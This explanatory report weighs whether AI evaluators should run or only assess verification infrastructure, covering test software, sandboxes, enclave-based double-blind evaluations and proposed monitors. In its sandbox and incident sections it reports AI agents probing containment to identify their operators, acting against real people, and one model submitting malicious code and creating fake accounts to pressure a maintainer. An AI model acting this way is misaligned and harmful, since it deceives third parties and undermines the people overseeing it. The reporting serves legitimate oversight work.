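# Should AI evaluators run verification infrastructure or only assess it?

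## AI evaluators and the infrastructure they could run

AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI systems, or audit the companies that build them, and report what they find. They include government institutes and private bodies. Their basic job is to give a model questions and tasks and score what it does. Serious testing requires software to run the tests, isolated computers to run them on, and records that other people can check. Evaluators built much of this infrastructure for themselves, and other bodies now use some of it. Researchers have also proposed more ambitious infrastructure, such as hardware that proves which test ran on which model, and permanent monitors in data centres.

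Verification infrastructure is the standing software, hardware, keys, registries and procedures that people use to check claims about an AI system and record the results. Each piece needs an operator to run it day to day and answer for whether it works. An evaluator could be that operator, or it could leave the job to someone else and only assess how well they do it.

### The evaluators and their powers

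The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is not a regulator. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and access to leading models before their release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI judged the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it wants to help shape good practice that could later feed into formal standards, and does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

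AISI also has no legal power to demand access to a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed this among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims. AISI's access therefore depends largely on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a sign that the US was softening its stance on international safety work.

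AISI's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become CAISSI. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The federal framework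 for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in August, is also voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also described a recent request that its staff report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring it standing and money.

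Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, is a research body that also works through cooperation. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Singapore institute belongs to a ten-member network of government institutes, along with AISI and CAISSI, and has written for the network on how to test a whole AI system rather than the model at its core.

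METR, a private American non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a newer non-profit, set out to develop standards for outside audits of leading developers and leave the auditing to others. Neither has legal authority over developers, though some legislators want to license private testers as "independent verification organisations".

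An evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine a model, and a developer with trade secrets to protect will usually allow less access than the evaluator would like. Harack explains in *AI Verification* (2026) that developers generally offer only "black box" access, which lets an evaluator put questions to the model and read its replies but not see the training data, the algorithms or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Much of the interest in new infrastructure comes from this problem. If the infrastructure can show an evaluator that a test ran properly without exposing what the developer wants to hide, the developer has less reason to refuse.

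### Five layers of infrastructure

Verification infrastructure falls roughly into five layers, which are at very different stages of development: test software, secure test environments, attestation and signing services, public registries of results, and standing monitors in data centres.

Test software is the most mature type of infrastructure that AI evaluators could run. The leading example is Inspect, which AISI released as open-source code in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them the same way on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI reported that by June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, other government institutions had adopted it, and the evaluator Apollo Research had replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial.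 METR has built a cloud platform on top of it. Each of these users runs its own copy, so the copies would keep working if AISI closed, although somebody would have to take over the maintenance.

A secure test environment is the closed-off set of computers in which a test takes place. Evaluators need one because they sometimes switch off a model's safety filters and ask it to attempt a cyberattack. AISI runs its own, and in June 2026 it published much of the design in an Engineering Playbook, with code where it could, so that others would not have to start from scratch. The playbook covers matching the strength of the containment to the danger of the work, auditing researchers' calls to model providers, and hosting the largest open models on supercomputers. Containment is hard to get right. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that, from inside a sandbox on the institute's platform, identified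 AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. AISI's *Incident Report* of August described agents under test that acted against real people and organisations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) sets out the changes the institute has made since then, which include tighter internet access and monitoring evaluations as they run. In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified environments.

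Attestation and signing services have got as far as pilots. They rest on three pieces of technology.

A signing key is a secret number. Its holder uses a fixed mathematical procedure to combine it with a file and produce a signature, a string of digits specific to that file and key. The holder also publishes a matching number, the public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. An evaluator could sign a test report this way, and an insurer in another country could check it without contacting the evaluator. The check shows who issued the report, but not whether the report is right. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign false reports that pass the same check.

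A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what is inside. The industry sells this as confidential computing, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips support it.

An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what code is running in such an environment. In a typical design, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code, a number that changes if any part of the code changes, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote evaluator compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code it inspected beforehand. If the two match and the chip is sound, the evaluator knows that the agreed test ran.

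With these pieces, a developer can keep its weights private while the evaluator keeps its test questions private. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other people's data without seeing it, has demonstrated such an exchange with AISI and the developer Anthropic. In March 2026 it also signed a research agreement with the US centre, which NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes as work on evaluations where data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. Harack thinks the method could be used at scale now for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by a great power, because commercial enclaves were not designed to withstand one. This work is still some way from a standing service where anyone could bring a model and receive a signed result.

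A public registry would let anyone look up what an evaluator found about a given model, with which test and on what date. Evaluators' web pages are currently a partial substitute. NIST lists its centre's assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and AISI posts its own, including a joint one with the NIST centre on Kimi K3. But an evaluator can stop publishing on its web pages. In August 2026, according to ABC News, members of Congress began asking why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. It had not stopped entirely, since NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model released that month.

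Evaluators also haven't settled what an entry should contain. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding material such as test questions on biological weapons, which could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. A full registry, with a common format and an operator obliged to keep it running, is still a proposal.

Standing monitors in data centres are further off still. They would keep a continuous record of what a centre's AI chips are doing, so that an outsider could later check whether the owner had kept to agreed rules. Harack sketches a version that might work even between rival states. While the owner's chips run, the hardware issues cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the data. These reveal nothing about the data, but the owner cannot later pass them off as belonging to different data. When a check is due, the owner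 brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints and run the agreed checks, and the other side learns only the result. Harack estimates that a full system needs a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking. Developers already run narrower monitors inside their own companies to watch what AI systems do there, and AISI has tested some of them by trying to defeat them.

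### Four roles, and who fills them

An evaluator can take four roles towards any of these layers:

- Setting the specification: writing down what the machinery must do. The network of government institutes did something close to this in July 2026, when it finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable scoring and the keeping of logs.
- Co-developing: building the machinery together with another party, often a supplier or the very developer under test. The US centre's agreement with OpenMined is an example.
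- Operating: running the machinery day to day and answering for it, as AISI does with its test environment.
- Assessing: examining machinery that is already running and reporting whether it works, as AISI did with the developers' internal monitors.

One body can hold several of these roles at once. AISI specified, built and runs its research platform, and in July 2026 its engineers described using frontier models to search that platform for misconfigurations. Such checks are sensible, but they are also self-review, the conflict that arises when a body judges its own work.

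| Layer | State in late 2026 | Specification | Co-development | Operation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | In use | AISI for Inspect; the network and NIST for testing practice | AISI with METR and other contributors | Each user runs its own copy | Anyone can read the code; no appointed assessor |
| Secure test environments | In use | Each evaluator for itself; AISI's playbook as a model | AISI, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | AISI and METR, each for its own tests | Mainly the operator itself |
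| Attestation and signing services | Pilots | No common specification | OpenMined with AISI and Anthropic; OpenMined with CAISSI | No known standing service | No known assessor |
| Public registries of results | Separate web pages; full registry proposed | No common format | None known | AISI and NIST, each for its own results | None known |
| Standing monitors in data centres | Proposed | Researchers' sketches | None known | None known | None known |

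No outside body has an established responsibility for checking the operator in the two layers that evaluators use every day. The other three layers largely lack operators, so governments can still choose who runs them.

### The question

Running a service that others rely on differs from running test software for one's own evaluations. If AISI's copy of Inspect breaks, AISI's tests stop until its engineers fix it. If AISI ran a signing service, and regulators, insurers and foreign governments acted on its signatures, a stolen key would cast doubt on every record signed with it, including the valid ones. Some of the harm would fall on the people who had acted on those records. Anyone who acts on a verification result is a relying party. Few exist so far, but the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, has an agreement under which the US centre will support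 AI evaluation during procurement.

Evaluators have to run tools for their own testing. The dispute is over whether they should also operate infrastructure that relying parties depend on, or only assess and perhaps specify it while another body runs it. The answer may well differ by layer. An evaluator has much less power over others if it maintains open-source software that every user runs for itself than if it holds the only signing key. Co-development is awkward either way, because an evaluator that helped build a system has a stake in its success even if someone else operates it.

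Existing mandates could allow AI evaluators to run verification infrastructure or only to assess it. AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised "technical tools for governance and regulation", and AISI today describes its work as research and "building infrastructure". However, a body that builds a tool can hand it over for others to run. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to develop Inspect into an industry standard and to help companies become trusted providers of assurance. They accept that this wider role would go beyond AISI's remit as a security research body and require a deliberate political decision.

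## How an attested evaluation works and what its operator controls

Whether evaluators should operate verification infrastructure depends partly on how much power an operator has. For attested evaluation, the best public evidence comes from a pilot that Google DeepMind and its partners announced on 27 August 2026. AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their questions or seeing the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. That label is generous, since Google had described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its Gemini 2.5 family (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026), and its stable version was already a year old. The test did still involve confidential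 material on both sides, because the weights were a trade secret and the questions were unpublished.

The pilot addressed the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface sends its questions in plain text. If those questions end up in training data, later models will score too well. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

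AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test suite run by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own questions to try to draw out content harmful specifically in Singapore.

### Keys, fingerprints and hidden code

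The evaluations ran on a rented virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. A secure enclave on such a machine uses three sets of keys:

- The chip's identity key. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
- The memory key. The chip creates a new one each time an enclave starts, encrypts everything in memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops.
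- The channel key. The enclave generates this as it boots and includes the public half in its attestation. Users can then be sure that their encrypted connection ends inside the software they checked.

As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs the full set of fingerprints. To identify the software they represent, a user can rebuild it from its public source code and compare the fingerprints. This only works if the build is reproducible, so that the same source code always produces the same file. The user also supplies a random number for the enclave to include in the attestation, which prevents an old attestation from being replayed as a new one.

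All of this protects one user from the owner of the cloud. A double-blind evaluation has two users, and each brings code that it may not want the other to read. OpenMined's solution relies on the fact that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are public and cannot send data over a network. Either party may hide parts of its code if a tool called syft-restrict confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The other party then knows that the hidden code cannot send its data out of the enclave, although it does not know what the code does.

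### The seven steps

Trask, Messing and colleagues divide the workflow into seven steps. The balance of power between the parties shifts as it goes on.

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and they agree to go ahead. Each holds its own material under its own keys, neither can see the other's, and either can walk away. Both can already influence the result, since the developer picks the version of the model and the evaluator picks the questions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another.

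2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. It starts the machine with a suitable operating system, drivers and PySyft, OpenMined's open-source program for coordinating the exchange. The new keys exist only inside the machine, and there is nothing secret there to see yet. Hosting gives that party one special power, which is to switch the enclave off. Trask and colleagues do not say which party launched the pilot's enclave, but Google owned the cloud and could have stopped the run in any case. A dishonest host could also load altered software that would distort the result, though the next step should expose it.

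3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and compares them with the ones it expects. The weights and questions are still with their owners, and either party can refuse to continue. In the intended design each party does the checking itself and relies only on the chip makers' certificates. In the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google therefore held signing keys that the evaluators had to rely on, and a false answer from those services could have concealed software that changed the result.

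4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake version of its model or test for the other to practise on. This step needs no access to the real assets. Either party can still withdraw, and a poor fake might cause errors but would not feed into the final result.

5. Each party sends its code and files over an encrypted connection into the enclave. Only the software inside can decrypt them, so neither the other party nor the cloud's staff should see the weights or the questions. Either party can stop the process by sending nothing, and the host can still shut the machine down. Encryption does nothing about a party that uploads the wrong model or a badly chosen set of questions.

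6. Each party reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and receives confirmation that those parts passed the check. No new keys come into play, and the weights and questions stay hidden. Nothing runs until both approve, so both have a veto. This review is also the main defence against a rigged result, because the code that runs a model could change its answers. In the pilot the review was incomplete. Gemini depends on Google's proprietary components, and replacing them all with open-source ones was too big an engineering job, so the parties could not inspect or check all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

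7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whichever recipients the parties chose beforehand. The host can cut the run short but should not be able to read it. In AVERI's evaluation, AVERI alone decrypted the questions and the model's answers, and its staff graded them. AVERI could have altered the result at that point without any attestation showing it, because an attestation covers the software in the enclave and people did the grading.

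AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score, so relying parties had no result to check. The pilot did show that two organisations can use the method on real secrets.

### Trust in Google, the chip makers and OpenMined

If the chips work as designed, encryption and attestation prevent cloud staff from reading the weights or questions from memory or disk, forging a chip's signature, or changing the software unnoticed. The parties still had to trust several organisations for protection against other kinds of cheating.

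The most important was Google, which owned both the model under test and the cloud, and whose services verified the attestation. It would not have needed Intel's help to issue a false verification. The general design, by contrast, assumes that a cloud owner could cheat only with the chip maker's help, which is unlikely if the two have no common interest. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, along with the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. However, they cannot reproduce an individual build, because each one takes Google's private signing keys as an input.

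The technical report supports the claim that Google could not see the evaluator's questions without abusing its verification services or hiding something in the code that nobody else had read. This is somewhat weaker than the statement by Isaac and colleagues that Google "cannot see" the questions. Seeing them would probably take deliberate misconduct, which is still a real improvement on the ordinary interface, where a routine logging system could capture them by accident.

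The parties also had to trust Intel and Nvidia, because the lowest layers of their chips' software are closed and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes them a poor tool for attacking a particular customer. They add that a user can reject versions older than a chosen minimum. Census Labs' *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, a security review of the same family of machines, found that isolation and attestation worked as intended but criticised the lack of firmware source code.

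Physical access is a more difficult issue. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud owner who physically inspected the memory would find only encrypted data. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among those that confidential computing does not stop, along with attacks that use side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from a working chip. Anyone who extracted the secrets inside a chip could also forge its attestations. In the pilot, the machine was in a Google data centre.

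Evaluators still have to trust the people who wrote the software, because an attestation identifies the software without showing that it is any good. A version of PySyft or the operating system with a bug would still have a valid fingerprint. PySyft's code is open to inspection, which helps if somebody competent inspects it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports more than 400 contributors and thanks Google for early funding. The technical report lists its lead author, Andrew Trask, under both Google and OpenMined. The model's developer and the supplier of the coordinating software therefore had ties to each other, though none of this suggests that anyone tampered with the software.

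### Two earlier designs

The 2026 pilot grew out of a smaller one. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked with AISI and Anthropic in 2024 to rehearse the exchange with public stand-ins for the secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced AISI's confidential questions. Each organisation kept its asset on its own servers until both had approved the code, then sent the asset to an enclave running on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The two sides shared a log of every action. The person who proposed the evaluation received the result, and the enclave shut down.

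With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation. Most of the recorded time went to people reading and approving code, and the 2026 team likewise found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. A standing service would spend much of its effort on this kind of coordination, whoever ran it.

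The rehearsal separated roles more cleanly than the later pilot did. Microsoft owned the cloud and ran the attestation services with Nvidia, while the model came from Anthropic. The 2026 pilot used real secrets, but the company being tested owned the cloud and verified the attestation.

Neither pilot gave the public a way to confirm that the model a company sells is the one that passed the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does. Their protocol has three steps:

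- Prepare. The developer can load its model into an enclave, which makes a smaller, compressed version. The enclave publishes an attestation linking the fingerprints of the two, so that others can see where the smaller one came from. Developers can skip this step if the original model fits.
- Audit. The auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions, which it has agreed with a regulator, and the developer uploads its encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It signs an attestation that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public registry.
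- Use. The developer serves the model to customers from another enclave, which looks up the registry entry and refuses to start if the model's fingerprint does not match. Each answer comes with an attestation, so a customer can check that it came from the audited model and see how that model scored.

This addresses the version-swapping that Bucknall and colleagues describe, if the developer serves its model from enclaves and customers check the attestations. The registry also makes the audit useful to people who took no part in it, something the double-blind pilot did not attempt.

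The prototype was slow and expensive. It used Amazon's enclaves, which had to run the model on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The team tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. For 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the AI chip. The enclave alone made the work about 2.2 times as expensive, and the enclave and ordinary processor together made it nearly 50 times as expensive as on the AI chip. The paper's introduction says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as AI chips, but that figure compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the AI chip.

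Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of under 5% extra computing for enclaves on H100 chips. The overhead is higher when an evaluator wants to look inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia chips while an AISI tool copied out the model's internal activity. The enclave added 33–38% to the running time, against 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the difference arose because the tool had to send the chips their instructions one at a time and the enclave encrypted each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, but they publish the breakdown and think a better-designed tool could recover some of the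 lost speed.

### Where to host the enclave

The 2024 team noted that either party or an outside provider could host the enclave. The cryptography is much the same in each case, but whom the parties have to trust depends on who hosts it.

If the developer hosts, as Google did, its weights never leave machines it controls, but the evaluator depends on the developer to keep the service running and not to attack its own hardware. If the evaluator hosts, the developer cannot switch the test off once it has begun, but it has to send encrypted weights to a building it does not control, and a flaw in the enclave could expose them. If an outside company hosts, as Microsoft did in 2024, neither party controls the machine, but both rely on that company, and the largest cloud companies also develop AI.

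*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) also proposes adapting the division of trust to the developer. It offers three deployment topologies, each distributing trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. The design is for tests that examine a model's internal computations, which can reveal abilities that the model suppresses when it answers questions. To the enclave it adds a standard interface, which would give evaluators useful signals from inside the model without exposing the weights, and a controlled exit, which would limit how much information could leave. The paper treats enclaves as ready for production but recommends a pilot facility to build and test the interface.

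Governments have not yet committed to running attested evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists. Under the US centre's cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, the two will use PySyft and its successors to carry out evaluations, according to NIST. The findings will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on productivity. NIST's announcement gives no duration, budget or intellectual property terms, and does not commit the centre to running a service for others.

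OpenMined's software is therefore part of both pilots and the US government's research. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did Pour Demain's work on enclaves, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026.

### The powers an operator keeps

A better version of the 2026 pilot would have fully reproducible software and would let each party verify the attestation for itself. The operator of a standing service built this way would still have six powers:

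- Admission: The operator decides who can bring a model or a test. Cryptography protects only the people who get in. Developers largely hold this power now, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, describes outside access as "dependent on developer discretion". An evaluator that ran the service would be deciding whether to admit other evaluators, some of them its competitors.

- Updates: A security fix changes the software's fingerprint, so users have to decide whether to accept the new one. Few will rebuild the software themselves, and most will probably rely on a list of approved versions. Microsoft publishes such a list for its confidential AI service, covering the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Whoever controls the list could approve a harmful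 version, and would probably get away with it unless somebody outside rebuilt the software and compared.

- Availability: The operator can turn off the machine, block its network connection or refuse to start it. NVIDIA states plainly that confidential computing is no defence against this. An operator that cannot see the answers will find it hard to time a shutdown to hide a bad result, but it can delay a test until after a product launch.

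- Logs: An attestation can prove that a run took place as agreed, but it does not reveal how many other runs there were. Meta tested 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4, as MINT Research confirmed from the original study, and Trask and colleagues cite the case as an example of a developer publishing only its top scorer. A complete public log would expose this, so the operator's decisions about what to record affect how much a good score means. Logs can also hold too much. If the application records its own inputs, the enclave will not prevent the questions from leaking.

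- Revocation: When someone finds a flaw in a chip or a program, the operator decides which fingerprints to stop accepting, how soon, and what to do about past results. Acting late leaves relying parties with results they should not trust, while acting hastily can halt sound evaluations. Census Labs found that the systems it reviewed had no way to revoke keys stored inside the virtual machine. An evaluator that ran the service would sometimes have to withdraw its own reports, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

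- Choice of hardware: The operator picks the chips, and everyone else then has to trust the company that made them. With Amazon's enclaves, that company also owns the cloud, so the usual assumption that two separate firms would have to collude no longer holds. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that relying parties can choose which attestation to believe. But this weakens confidentiality, since one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions. An operator that uses a single maker avoids that risk and becomes dependent on one supplier.

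## The case for evaluators running the infrastructure

The operator of an evaluation service decides who can use it, what goes into the logs and when to switch it off. One view is that evaluators should hold these powers, because finding problems is their job. The case for this draws on several authors and rests on four claims:

- Whoever controls the means of testing controls what a test can find.
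- Running a system teaches an evaluator where it is weak.
- No neutral body is ready to run the infrastructure instead.
- An evaluator that borrows its access can lose it.

Critics reply that an evaluator that runs the infrastructure would be reviewing its own work. Supporters can answer that an evaluator using borrowed equipment already has a conflict of interest, since it has a reason not to upset the lender.

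### Control over what a test can find

The most systematic evidence on control comes from Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Their framework, called PAAI after its four parts, asks what an evaluator controls and what it has to borrow:

- Power: Who decides what to test and how? And who controls the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs? The paper calls these design authority and infrastructure authority.
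- Access: On what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: Are the resources good enough for a rigorous test, and does the test fit the place where people will use the system?
- Independence: Can the evaluator choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

Design authority has two levels. Framework authority lets an evaluator set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer, while content authority only lets it add tasks or translations within rules that others have set. An evaluator has infrastructure authority if it controls its resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will.

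The paper classifies evaluators by whether they have authority to design tests and to run them. Having both is "constrained independence", since money still limits the evaluator. Having only design authority is "dependent innovation", only running tests that others designed is "execution without design", and having neither authority is "extractive collaboration".

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They began with more than 200 sources and examined 47 closely. Three researchers coded every case separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

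| Project | Work | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test | Kenya's AI safety institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili | External | External | None |
| Agentic joint test | Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Measured cultural bias in medical models, using published knowledge of African herbal remedies | External | External | Not assessed |
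| Barcelona ultrasound study | Tested an image model on fetal scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Translated two English benchmarks into six African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets covering 64 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three tasks into 17 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
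| Qhala | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark, HealthBench | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Built and tested a small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African-led | African-led | High |
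| SAfriSenti | Classified the sentiment of tweets in five Southern African languages | African-led | African-led | High |

The main finding is that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The clearest example is Uhura, a benchmark designed by Masakhane, an African research community. Masakhane tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, so it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have stopped the testing of its models by closing the account. OpenAI also supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

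None of the five projects that benchmarked capabilities documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the developer's decision to release it.

The authors concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is "partly built into the definitions", because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests. Their scoring rules make the problem worse. A team scores "partial" if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A team that designed its own tests on borrowed infrastructure therefore could not have scored "high", however freely it worked in practice.

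The cases are better evidence that dependence is common than that providers abuse it. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, and none of their access programmes renewed automatically. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers could publish. The paper reports no case of a provider cutting off a team over an unwelcome result. It relies instead on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on the industry's computers feel pressure even when nobody censors them.

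The two projects with high independence owned little computing hardware. Sunbird used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end chips, while SAfriSenti combined university computers with rented cloud services. Neither ran a service for anyone else. The paper therefore supports evaluators controlling the resources for their own tests, which few people dispute, but it gives weaker support for an evaluator controlling a service that regulators and insurers rely on.

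### When evaluators host other evaluators

The African results might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check, Adan and colleagues also coded who did what in three joint tests by the ten-member network of government institutes:

- In November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks.
- In February 2025, Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models on its own platform, Moonshot, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The UK's AISI led a separate cybersecurity strand.
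- In July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore's led on data leakage and fraud, and AISI led on cybersecurity.

This produced 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise, except that the United States did not join the third. The report on the pilot names only its leaders, so seven of the records have no documented role. Of the other 22, eight are for institutes that led, all of which also ran models. Five are for institutes that ran models without leading, and nine are for institutes that translated, annotated, analysed or wrote tasks, with no record of their running a model.

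Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in the second exercise to writing new tasks in the third, but Singapore's institute ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the third exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's did not run models. Canada's institute ran none in either exercise, so national income cannot fully explain why some institutes did not run models. It is unclear from the documents whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, and a report may omit work that a participant did. Kenya's participation in two of these exercises accounts for two of the twelve African cases, so the joint tests extend the African evidence but do not independently confirm it.

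The paper suggests that this division of labour may affect quality. In the agent tests, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and the disagreement was generally worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya's had no control over the scoring. The authors accept that they cannot show the lack of control caused the errors. The previous exercise does not fit the pattern well. Its automated scorer disagreed with reviewers most often on Japanese, in 18.9% of cases, although Japan's institute had co-led the exercise and run its own tests.

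Singapore's institute and AISI are evaluators, and running the platforms gave them the control that supporters of this position want evaluators to have. It also left other evaluators dependent on them. An evaluator that builds shared infrastructure to avoid depending on a developer can make its peers depend on it instead. The paper proposes guaranteeing every participant certain rights: direct access to models and computing, leadership of at least one area, including its scoring, written terms that last several years, and freedom to publish separately and reuse the tools. An evaluator could still run the service under these conditions, but it would give up some of the control that made running it attractive.

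### What evaluators learn by running systems

The second argument is that evaluators learn things from running a system that they would miss by reading about one. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an example from July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm, but it tightened its security and now requires containment to hold whether or not the model behaves as expected.

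An institute that had only inspected other people's test environments would probably have learned this more slowly, and only if the operator chose to tell it. But other evaluators can now learn much of it from AISI's publications without having an incident of their own. Learning it firsthand was also risky, and evaluators may also lack the staff to run such systems safely.

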